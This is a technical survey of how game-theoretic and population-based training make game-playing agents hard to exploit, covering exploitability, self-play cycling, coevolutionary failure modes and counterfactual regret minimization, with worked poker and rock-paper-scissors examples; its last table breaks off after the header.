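# Population-based and game-theoretic training to make game-playing agents hard to exploit

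## Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Population-based and game-theoretic training methods aim to produce game-playing agents that are hard to exploit. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a reward, becomes good at beating the opponents it trains against, but it can still lose badly to an opponent trained solely to beat it. Some proposed remedies train a population of agents together, while others change how a single agent learns from playing itself. Comparing these methods requires a precise definition of "hard to exploit", which game theory provides, at least for games between two players with opposed interests.

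### Games, policies and equilibrium

Most of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that contests between two teams, such as the video game Dota 2, mostly behave the same way.

Poker is a game of imperfect information because neither player sees the other's cards, whereas in chess both players see the whole position. Rock-paper-scissors also has imperfect information, because each player moves without seeing the other's move. A player's information state is everything the player knows at a decision point, which in poker means their own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far. If two deals differ only in the opponent's cards, the player is in the same information state in both and has to treat them alike.

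A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in each information state. A pure policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a mixed policy randomizes. Games of perfect information always have an optimal pure policy, but under imperfect information optimal play often has to be random, as Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*. For example, opponents soon stop calling a poker player who bets only with good hands.

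Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average winnings of player 1 when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Player 2 then wins −J(π₁, π₂). A best response to a fixed policy is one that earns the most possible against it, and there is always a pure one, because randomizing gains nothing against an opponent who will not react. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by deviating alone. John von Neumann proved the central fact about these games, the minimax theorem, in 1928:

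max over π₁ of min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of J(π₁, π₂)

The left side is the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee against an opponent who knows π₁ and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 when player 1 knows π₂ and picks the best reply. The two payoffs are equal, and this amount is called the value of the game. An optimal player could therefore announce its policy in advance without losing anything.

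Schmid shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the policies with this worst-case guarantee are exactly those that appear in Nash equilibria, which is why so much of the field treats finding an equilibrium and becoming unexploitable as one task. The game's value need not be zero, since the rules may favour one seat. If the players swap seats, though, the advantage cancels, and a player who follows an equilibrium in both seats cannot lose on average to anyone.

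### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Agents for large games practically never reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is exploitability, which Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write as:

expl(π) = [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

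Here π = (π₁, π₂) is the agent's policy for both seats. In the first term, the agent plays π₂ in seat 2, and the maximum over all seat 1 policies π₁′ is what a best response wins against it. In the second term, the agent plays π₁ in seat 1, and the opponent in seat 2 chooses the policy that minimizes J. The minus sign converts the agent's payoff into the opponent's, and dividing by two averages over the seats. Exploitability is therefore what a worst-case opponent wins per game when it plays each seat half the time. It is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium.

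The formula does not require the value of the game, v, which is convenient because nobody knows v for large games. The first term is v plus whatever the agent gives away in seat 2, and the second is v minus whatever it gives away in seat 1, so subtracting them cancels v. Many papers do not divide by two and report the sum of these two amounts as NashConv, so published figures for the same agent can differ by a factor of two.

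Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the agent uses the same policy in both seats. The middle columns give the opponent's average winnings for each possible reply.

| Agent's policy | Reply: rock | Reply: paper | Reply: scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ½ rock, ¼ paper, ¼ scissors | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | ¼ |
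| ⅓ each (uniform) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the middle row plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for a net ½ − ¼ = ¼. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose, so paper is the best response. In the formula, the first term is ¼ and the second is −¼. Their difference is ½, and half of that is ¼. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and so does any other pure policy. The uniform policy is the equilibrium, so its exploitability is 0.

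The uniform policy only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, so being unexploitable is a different skill from exploiting others. Always playing paper wins an average of ¼ per round against the half-rock policy, even though it is four times as exploitable.

### Why win rates mislead

The last point also applies to serious game-playing programs. A win rate is an average over the opponents a program faced, while exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents. A weakness in a program's policy therefore doesn't affect its tournament results if no entrant exploits it.

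The clearest evidence comes from poker. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) computed exact best responses to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The programs played two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. They measured winnings and losses in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. A program that folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win about 50.

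Rockhopper, the competition's top-ranked program, lost to none of the other six head to head, yet a best response would win 300 per game from it. Hyperborean.IRO lost to Rockhopper by 3 but was exploitable for only 135. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by 9 and won the competition's bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against the field, but it was exploitable for 399. Johanson and colleagues caution that an opponent who did not already know a program's complete policy would be unlikely to win that much from it.

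A narrow defeat can be just as uninformative about how exploitable an agent is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards, using a standard policy gradient method (one that shifts probability toward actions that did better than expected). A near-equilibrium policy beat the agent by 0.72 per game, less than a third of the 2.4 or so that a best response would have won. A best response wins slightly less than that from a player who acts at random.

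Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard an agent's weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly better. The paper suggests also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it finds the winning line. That seems sensible, although the result then depends on the attacker.

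### Exact values and lower bounds

To compute a best response exactly, an algorithm holds the agent's policy fixed and works backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the opponent's information states, it weights each possible hidden situation by the probability that chance and the agent's policy lead to it, then picks the action with the highest weighted value. At chance events and the agent's own decisions, it averages over the possible outcomes. The value it computes for the start of the game is the best response's expected payoff. The algorithm needs only one pass, but the conventional version visits every state of the game.

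Computing a best response is trivial in small games. Leduc hold'em has 936 information states, according to *StratFormer* (2026), and Timbers and colleagues say the calculation takes 30 microseconds. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, and visiting them all at three billion per second would take about ten years.

Johanson and colleagues cut this computation to just over a day on 72 processors by using the structure of poker. The betting is public and only the private cards are hidden, so their algorithm goes through the public events once, tracking the probabilities of all the private hands (up to 1,326 per player). Hands have a strict ranking, which makes them quick to compare at the end of a game. Suits are largely interchangeable, which shrinks the public tree by a factor of about 21 if the agent's policy treats equivalent suits alike. The remaining computation splits into 24,570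 independent parts that can run in parallel. Rudolph and colleagues have since released fast exact calculations for five games with millions of information states.

Such tricks are not enough for very large games. Timbers and colleagues give figures of roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points for no-limit hold'em, in which players choose their bet sizes, and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. But once one player's policy is fixed, the game is an ordinary single-agent problem for the other player. Researchers can therefore train an attacker by reinforcement learning, with or without search, and measure how much it wins. A true best response wins at least that much, so the attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

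How loose the bound is depends on the attacker, and it can be loose even for very simple players. Timbers and colleagues tested their attacker on simple policies in a version of no-limit hold'em with only four betting actions, where they knew the most an attacker could win. It won 99% of that amount against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against one who always calls. An older attacker, built on a poker-specific rule of thumb, won 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller.

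Failure to find any exploit is even weaker evidence. In chess, the same team's attacker learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but not the later ones. The team's explanation is that the attacker never won against the later versions, so it had nothing to learn from.

Researchers currently fix the attacker's budget and compare agents only at that budget. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, train ten attackers for each seat, keep the most successful one for each and add the two results. They used this measure on 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, to compare an existing training algorithm with a version that also practises inside a learned model of the game. Attackers won about 0.36 against the existing algorithm and 0.17 against the modified version, while head-to-head play showed no difference in win rate. The ranges across training runs overlap, so the gap is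 suggestive at best, but win rates can easily miss differences of this kind.

### Where the guarantee ends

All of this depends on the game being two-player and zero-sum. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but outside this class an equilibrium policy does not guarantee its player any particular payoff.

Ge and colleagues use a three-player voting game to show why. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0; otherwise the two players in the majority get ½ each and the player in the minority loses 1. "Everyone picks 0" and "everyone picks 1" are both equilibria, since anyone who deviates alone ends up in the minority. A player who follows the first while the other two follow the second loses 1 in every round. Flipping a coin cuts the average loss against such a pair to ½, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

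If the players in a two-player zero-sum game each compute an equilibrium independently and play their own part of it, the resulting pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. With three players, the choice of equilibrium matters, and no player controls it alone. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium. There are infinitely many such spacings, so players who each pick one independently will almost certainly not end up evenly spaced.

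The same problem can also arise with two players if the game is not zero-sum. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) gives the standard example, the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see opera or football. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to football. If each follows a different equilibrium, they spend the evening apart. Adding a dummy third player whose payoff offsets the couple's combined payoff makes the game zero-sum but leaves the problem in place, so the zero-sum property alone does not prevent it.

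One can still calculate exploitability in such games. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for any number of players as the average amount that each could gain by deviating alone. A score of zero still means the policies form an equilibrium, but it does not bound what a player loses when several others change their policies at once. Researchers have not agreed on what the goal should be instead. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm stopped looking for a theoretical target and aimed to build a program that consistently beats strong humans, which they did.

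In two-player zero-sum games, the usual target is a Nash equilibrium, and researchers disagree mainly about how to reach it. Plain self-play can cycle without converging. The main alternatives are counterfactual regret minimization, fictitious play and policy-space response oracles, league training with exploiter agents, and regularized self-play. Rudolph and colleagues argue that well-tuned generic policy gradient methods match or beat these more elaborate methods. Other researchers question the target and prefer to exploit weak opponents at a bounded risk.

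## How training against an opponent can cycle, forget or stall

An agent that trains against learning opponents is rewarded for beating the ones it currently meets, so the policy that earns the most reward changes as the opponents change. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) points out that an agent's measured performance, and even its rank, can therefore change just because its opponents have changed.

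Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from competitive coevolution, a branch of evolutionary computation. Two populations of candidate solutions, often called hosts and parasites, evolve against each other. The candidates with the most wins reproduce, with random mutations.

### Cycling and forgetting

The simplest training rule replaces an agent with a best response to its previous version. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. This repeated return to earlier policies is called cycling. Each version beats the one before it in every round, but all of them are equally exploitable.

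Forgetting means that an agent can no longer beat an opponent it used to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that switches from paper to scissors can no longer beat rock. This loss is unavoidable because no single move beats both rock and paper. In larger games, one policy can counter many opponents by reacting to what it sees, but it may still lose a counter that no current opponent tests. If a chess program's opponents all stop playing a certain opening, the program gains nothing by remembering how to respond to it.

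The win rate against the current opponent doesn't reveal either problem. A better check is how often the newest generation's best player beats the best players of earlier generations. Funes and Pujals credit this check to Cliff and Miller in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*.

### Orbits in matching pennies

Gradient methods change a policy in small steps instead of jumping to a best response, but they can cycle too. Matching pennies shows why. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, and write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so 0 means showing heads half the time and 1 means always showing heads. Player 1's average winnings are J = xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0.

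Player 1 follows the gradient of J upwards and player 2 follows it downwards:

dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer. If player 1 favours heads, player 2 drifts towards tails to avoid a match. Player 1 follows, player 2 drifts back to heads, and so on.

Actual training takes discrete steps. If both players update at the same moment with step size η, then x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx, which gives

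x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The players now spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, their distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step, doubling about every 140 steps, until a probability reaches 0 or 1. If they take turns instead, so that player 2 responds to x′ rather than x, the quantity x² + ηxy + y² stays constant, which keeps them on an ellipse around the equilibrium.

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, make an action's probability grow or shrink in proportion to how much better or worse than average the action does. In matching pennies, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant under these dynamics, so the players' strategies again move in closed loops.

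When the players take turns, the time-averaged policy approaches the equilibrium, although the current policy never does. Each change in y equals −η times the new x, so the average of x over K steps is (y₀ − y_K)/(ηK), where y₀ and y_K are the first and last values of y. Since y stays bounded, this average shrinks towards zero as K grows. The same argument works for y.

*Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras, 2022) studies the same patterns in two-player zero-sum games with any payoff matrix. The players use mirror descent, a generalization of gradient descent that can keep probabilities valid. The last column of the table gives bounds on average regret, which is how much more the players would have earned per step by always playing their best fixed choice in hindsight. As average regret approaches zero, the players' average policies approach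 equilibrium.

| How the players update | Path of the current policies | Average regret after K steps, at most proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Cycles around equilibrium | 1/K (K measures time) |
| Simultaneously | Moves away from equilibrium | 1/K^(1/2) |
| In turns | Stays closer to the continuous cycle | 1/K^(2/3) |
| Each responding to the other's next policy | Converges to equilibrium | 1/K |

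An agent that plays its final policy doesn't benefit if only the average of its policies over training is good. Counterfactual regret minimization therefore uses the average policy, while regularized self-play adds a penalty that makes successive policies move toward an equilibrium instead of circling it.

### Beating the last version without improving

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) designed three "number games" simple enough to show these problems directly. They distinguish a player's perceived performance, measured against its current opponents, from its performance by an external standard.

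In their intransitive game, a policy is just a pair of numbers. Two policies compete on the number in which they are closer, and the higher value wins. Raising both numbers is the obvious way to improve, so their sum is a natural yardstick. Now consider a learner that starts at (2, 1):

- (−1, 2) beats (2, 1), because their second numbers are closer and 2 is more than 1.
- (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), because their first numbers are closer and 0 is more than −1.
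- (2, 1) beats (0, 0), because their second numbers are closer and 1 is more than 0.

A learner that moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) to (0, 0) beats its previous position each time, yet the sum of its two numbers falls from 3 to 1 to 0. Moving back to (2, 1) then gives it a third win.

Training does not necessarily follow such a cycle, even when one exists. Funes and Pujals analysed a hill climber, which makes a small random change to its policy and keeps the change if the new policy beats the old one. The outcome depends on the average of all the winning changes. If this average change would also win, the hill climber improves steadily, and its later versions beat its early ones more and more reliably. If the average is zero, it wanders at random. If the average change would lose, the hill climber moves steadily towards policies that lose to its early versions, even though each version beats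 the one before.

The hill climber makes progress in Watson and Pollack's game, despite the cycles. Perfect balance, which produces the random walk, is a rare special case. Testing many changes at once and keeping the best helps in the misleading games but does not prevent the random walk. These results come from two-number games with a very regular structure, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

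### Disengagement

Populations disengage when one beats the other so completely that results no longer distinguish good players from bad ones. If every host loses every contest, all hosts score the same and selection cannot favor the better ones. The chess attacker that never beat the later AlphaZero-style programs was in a similar position.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, demonstrated disengagement in a deliberately trivial game. Each player is a string of 100 bits, all initially 0, and the player with more 1s wins. Two populations of 25, called hosts and parasites, evolved against each other, with each player meeting five random opponents. The experimenters gave the parasites an advantage by having mutations set a bit to 1 with probability 75%, compared with 50% for hosts.

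In a typical run, the populations disengaged around generation 150 and again from generation 250 to 500. Without selection, both drifted back towards what mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for parasites and 50 for hosts. Only a large chance mutation could re-engage them.

The proposed remedy was to reduce the parasites' "virulence" by no longer rewarding them for winning as often as possible. Let x be a parasite's win rate divided by that of the best current parasite. Its reproductive fitness becomes

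f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

which peaks at x = λ. With λ = 1, the most successful parasites are the fittest, as usual. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best has a fitness of 1, while the best has 0.89. With λ = 0.5, the best parasite's fitness is zero. Parasites that sometimes lose therefore reproduce more, and their losses show which hosts are better.

When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the same run with the same random seed but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, the second disengagement disappeared. When they used λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both ended up with more 1s than either would have reached alone. These are single illustrative runs, but they found the same pattern across a range of mutation rates and tournament sizes. Larger populations and more opponents per player also made disengagement less likely.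 Their earlier paper, *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), applied the idea to sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that sort a list), and the results suggested that it could help there too.

This remedy weakens the opposition. If λ is too low, the populations stay engaged but stagnate below the optimum. The best λ changes during training, and Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust it automatically.

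### Overspecialization and mediocre stability

An overspecialized agent exploits the quirks of its training opponents and does badly against others. This happened in Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short assembly programs, called warriors, that share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and mutate warriors, and evolved one against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% were beaten or tied by at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them.

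A mediocre stable state is a training equilibrium in which neither population is under pressure to change, although better policies exist. Unlike in disengagement, both sides still win some games. *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (Ficici and Pollack, 1998) describes agents that appear to compete but keep one another within a narrow part of the game, so nothing forces them to learn more.

Cartlidge and Bullock built a game in which a standard remedy for overspecialization leads to mediocre stability. Hosts try to match parasites' bits, and parasites try to avoid being matched. Each contest uses only the positions where the parasite has a 1 or only those where it has a 0. If the parasite has many 1s, the contest usually uses the 1s. A host can specialize by having mostly 1s or mostly 0s, or be a generalist with about half of each.

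One remedy is fitness sharing. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, introduced a competitive version and tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the players who beat it. If ten players beat an opponent, each gets a tenth of a point, but the only player to beat an opponent gets the whole point. This protects players with unusual abilities even if they win few games.

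Cartlidge and Bullock tried every combination of sharing and reduced virulence in the matching game:

| Training | Typical outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | Hosts swing between mostly 1s and mostly 0s as parasites evade them; some disengagement |
| Fitness sharing | Hosts split into two groups of specialists and stay there |
| Reduced virulence (λ = 0.5) | Hosts become generalists |
| Both | Hosts split into specialists at first, then become generalists |

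Sharing stopped the cycling, but the populations settled into a mediocre stable state. The host population won about half its contests, while each host was extremely vulnerable in one half of the game. Parasites gained nothing by changing, because a move towards more 1s or more 0s would have made them lose more often to one group of specialists. Reduced virulence ended this stalemate by rewarding parasites for winning less often, which relieved the pressure on hosts to specialize.

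A population can therefore contain many kinds of player and still disengage if all of them lose to every opponent.

### Keeping old opponents

The most direct way to address forgetting is to keep testing agents against past opponents. Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame" saves good players from earlier generations for this purpose. A player that has lost its counter to an old policy then scores worse, which makes returning to an earlier point in a cycle less rewarding. Rosin and Belew combined the hall of fame with "shared sampling", a method for choosing a strong and varied set of opponents.

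The hall of fame takes more computation every generation, because each saved opponent adds games to play. Players can face a random sample of it instead, but the sample may miss the one old opponent that would expose a player's weakness.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much such a memory helps in Core War. Their system evolves warriors in rounds, and each new warrior has to beat the champions of the previous K rounds. They ran it from 96 starting warriors and counted cycles, meaning sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found many cycles when K was 1. Raising K to 10, which covered all previous champions, cut the number of cycles by 77%.

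This count measures how much the champions resemble rock-paper-scissors, not how often training returned to an old strategy. Despite the cycles, the share of unfamiliar human-written warriors that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds for every value of K, including 1. This fits Funes and Pujals' finding that a learner can improve steadily in a game full of cycles.

As the memory of old champions grows, each new one matters less, so the training target changes more and more slowly. Funes and Pujals also proved that in the perfectly balanced number games, a hill climber still wanders at random even if every new version must beat the previous N versions.

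### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

How much protection a learner needs depends on how cyclic its game is. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a way to separate the two parts. Let A(i, j) be what policy i wins on average from policy j, and let f(i) be the average of A(i, j) over all the policies j under consideration. Then

A(i, j) = [f(i) − f(j)] + C(i, j)

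The bracket is the transitive part, which behaves like a difference between skill ratings. The remainder C is the cyclic part, and it averages to zero for every policy.

Suppose we add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, a dud that loses to the other three and ties with itself. Rock, paper and scissors each win one more pairing than they lose, so each has a rating of ¼, while the dud has a rating of −¾. The difference of 1 between rock's rating and the dud's fully explains why rock beats the dud. Rock and paper have equal ratings, so paper's win over rock is entirely cyclic.

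Self-play is enough in a purely transitive game, because any policy that beats the current one has a higher rating and also beats everything the current one beats. In a purely cyclic game, all ratings are zero, so beating the current policy doesn't show that a new policy is stronger overall. But ratings are averages over a chosen set of policies, so the division into transitive and cyclic parts depends on that set as much as on the game itself.

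Most games people play seem to combine transitive skill with cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that these games are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents transitive skill and width represents how many policies form cycles at that level. There are few ways to play perfectly or as badly as possible, but many mediocre styles that beat one another in cycles.

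The claim implies that if a population is large enough to cover the cycles at one level, any policy that beats all of it must come from a higher level. In the game with the dud, a learner that trains only against rock can switch to paper without becoming any stronger, but a policy that beats rock, paper and scissors has to be stronger than all three. This guarantee requires the largest population at the widest level, and a learner past that level can manage with fewer opponents. The learner must still find a policy that beats the entire population, which training may fail to do.

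The evidence for the shape is fairly good but partly depends on which policies researchers sample. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles exist in a broad class of games, and they found the predicted shape in samples of policies from nine games, including tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found it in records of over a billion games between human players. Neither kind of sample provides much evidence about policies trained specifically to beat one very strong agent. If such policies exist but nobody has trained them yet, the tip may be wider than it looks.

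## Counterfactual regret minimization

A pool of past opponents protects an agent from exploitation only if it contains the right ones. Regret minimization has a guarantee that does not depend on the pool or on how cyclic the game is. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the average of the players' policies over training approaches an equilibrium, even though their current policies may keep cycling. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the standard algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).

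### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players meet T times, using policies π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ in game t, and write u for player 1's average winnings. Player 1's average regret, measured against the best single policy in hindsight, is

R₁ = [ max over π₁′ of (1/T) Σₜ J(π₁′, π₂ᵗ) ] − u

Researchers call this external regret. It holds the opponent's play fixed and ignores how the opponent would have reacted.

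Now let π̄₂ be the policy that picks one of player 2's T policies at random before a game and follows it throughout. Any π₁′ earns the same against π̄₂ as it would have earned on average over the T games, so the first term of R₁ is the maximum of J(π₁′, π̄₂). By the same reasoning, player 2's average regret is R₂ = u − min over π₂′ of J(π̄₁, π₂′). Adding the two cancels u:

R₁ + R₂ = max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π̄₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π̄₁, π₂′)

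The right side is twice the exploitability of the average policies, so their exploitability equals the mean of the two players' average regrets. If neither average regret exceeds ε, exploitability is at most ε and neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating alone, which is why the average policies are usually said to form a 2ε-equilibrium. The argument needs a zero-sum game because u cancels only if one player's winnings are the other's losses.

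### Regret matching

Each player therefore needs a rule that drives its own regret towards zero. Regret matching keeps a running total of regret for each action and plays each action with probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, it plays uniformly at random.

The table shows three rounds of rock-paper-scissors for one player. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the first two rounds, and the third continues from there. Each triple lists rock, paper and scissors in that order.

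| Round | Player | Opponent | New regrets | Total regrets | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, ⅓, ⅔ |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | ⅙, ½, ⅓ |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

In round 1, the player lost 1 point by playing rock. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. After round 3, the policy happens to be the equilibrium, but the next round will move it away again, whatever the players do.

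The proof that regret shrinks is short if regret compares each action with the policy's expected winnings instead of with one sampled move. Let R⁺(a) be the positive part of action a's total and r(a) its new regret. The policy's expected winnings are the weighted average of what the actions earn, so the new regrets, weighted by the policy, average to zero. Since the policy is proportional to R⁺, it follows that Σ R⁺(a) r(a) = 0. The sum of the squared positive totals therefore grows by at most Σ r(a)² per round, which is no more than |A|L², where |A| is the number of actions and L the range of payoffs. After T rounds, no total exceeds L√(|A|T), and average regret is at most

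L√|A| / √T

*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) credits this bound to the statistician David Blackwell. It holds for any sequence of opponent moves, even if the opponent knows the rule and predicts every policy. In rock-paper-scissors, L is 2 and |A| is 3, so 120,000 rounds guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01.

### Counterfactual regret

A game with several decisions is harder because it has far too many complete policies to treat each one as a single action. Kuhn poker, for example, has three cards numbered 1 to 3. Each player antes one chip and receives one card, and player 1 acts first. A player may pass or bet one more chip. Passing after a bet (folding) gives up the pot, and otherwise the higher card wins. Each player has only six information states with two actions each, but that already makes 2⁶ = 64 pure policies, and every further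 state at least doubles the number.

CFR instead runs regret matching separately in each information state. This requires a measure of how good an action is in that state alone. The counterfactual value of action a in information state s is

v(s, a) = Σ over h in s of p(h) × w(h, a)

Here h is a hidden situation the player might be in, such as facing a particular opposing card. The weight p(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent lead to h, assuming the player always chooses the actions that lead there. The term w(h, a) is what the player wins on average after choosing a in h if both players then follow their current policies. An action's counterfactual regret is its counterfactual value minus the average counterfactual value of all available actions, weighted by how often the current policy chooses each one.

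Suppose player 1 holds the 2 and passes, and player 2 bets. Player 2 must hold the 1 or the 3. Chance deals each combination with probability 1/6, and in the first iteration everyone plays at random, so player 2 bets half the time. Each situation has a weight of 1/12. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3. Hence

v(fold) = 1/12 × (−1) + 1/12 × (−1) = −1/6

v(call) = 1/12 × 2 + 1/12 × (−2) = 0

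The random policy is worth −1/12, halfway between the values of folding and calling. The regret is −1/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling, so player 1 will always call here in the second iteration.

After the same update in the other information states, player 2 always bets after a pass when holding the 1 or the 3, which raises both weights to 1/6. Player 1 now always bets at once with the 2 and so never reaches this decision, but CFR still updates it. Folding is worth −1/3 and calling 0. Since player 1's policy is to call, the new regrets are −1/3 and 0, and the totals become −5/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling.

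If the weights included player 1's own probability of reaching this point, this second update would be zero. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, leaving that probability out lets updates continue at rarely visited states. Otherwise a player might avoid a good line of play indefinitely because it once played the later decisions badly. The weights must still include the probabilities of chance and the opponent, because these determine how likely each opposing card is and how much the decision matters.

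The average policy instead weights each iteration's policy in a state by the player's own probability of reaching that state in that iteration. In the example, the first iteration has weight ½ and the second has weight 0, so the average policy still folds half the time. This weighting reproduces π̄, the policy that picks one iteration at random and follows that iteration's policy for a whole game.

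### The bound and actual performance

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of its positive counterfactual regrets. Applying the regret matching bound in every state then limits player i's average regret to

L |Iᵢ| √|A| / √T

where |Iᵢ| is the number of player i's information states and |A| is the largest number of actions in any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations, and a game with ten times as many states needs a hundred times as many iterations for the same guarantee.

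The bound shows that CFR converges, but it is very loose and so a poor guide to how long convergence takes. For Kuhn poker, it is about 34/√T. CFR starts from uniform random play, which has an exploitability of 0.458 according to Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026), in *BluffJAX*, so the bound is higher than the exploitability of random play for roughly the first 5,000 iterations. Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to a simplified limit hold'em with 57 million information states. If these are split evenly between the players, the general bound falls below the full range of payoffs only after more than 10¹⁵ iterations. In practice, two billion iterations brought exploitability within the simplified game down to 2.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Zinkevich and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for poker, and Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy-CFR*, likewise note that measured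 regret is much lower than the 2007 bound.

### Forgetting old regrets

Most later versions of CFR converge faster by giving less weight to earlier iterations. *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) introduced the best-known version, CFR+, which resets negative cumulative regrets to zero after every iteration.

The Kuhn example shows why resetting helps. Suppose that from the third iteration on, player 2 bets only with the 3. Folding is then correct, and its regret rises by 1/6 per iteration as long as player 1 keeps calling. Under ordinary CFR, the regret for folding starts at −5/12 and takes three iterations to become positive. With a reset, it starts at 0, and player 1 folds two-thirds of the time after one iteration.

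Tammelin and colleagues prove more generally that the resetting rule's regret, measured against the best sequence of actions that switches k − 1 times, is at most k times the usual bound. With a single switch, the regret of ordinary regret matching may grow in proportion to T. CFR+ has no better guaranteed rate of convergence to equilibrium than CFR, but it converged faster in experiments. On random games with 1,000 actions per player, CFR reached an exploitability of 0.001 after 510 iterations and CFR+ after 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, whereas CFR had not done so after 10,000.

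CFR+ still converges slowly when some actions are very bad mistakes. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) illustrates this with a player choosing between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration, the player chooses each action with equal probability and gets an average payoff of about −333,333, so the first two actions start with regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. Each later iteration changes these regrets by at most 1, so CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the second action. Linear CFR, which gives iteration t a weight of t, needs 970.

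| Version | Stored regrets | Weight of iteration t in the average policy |
|---|---|---|
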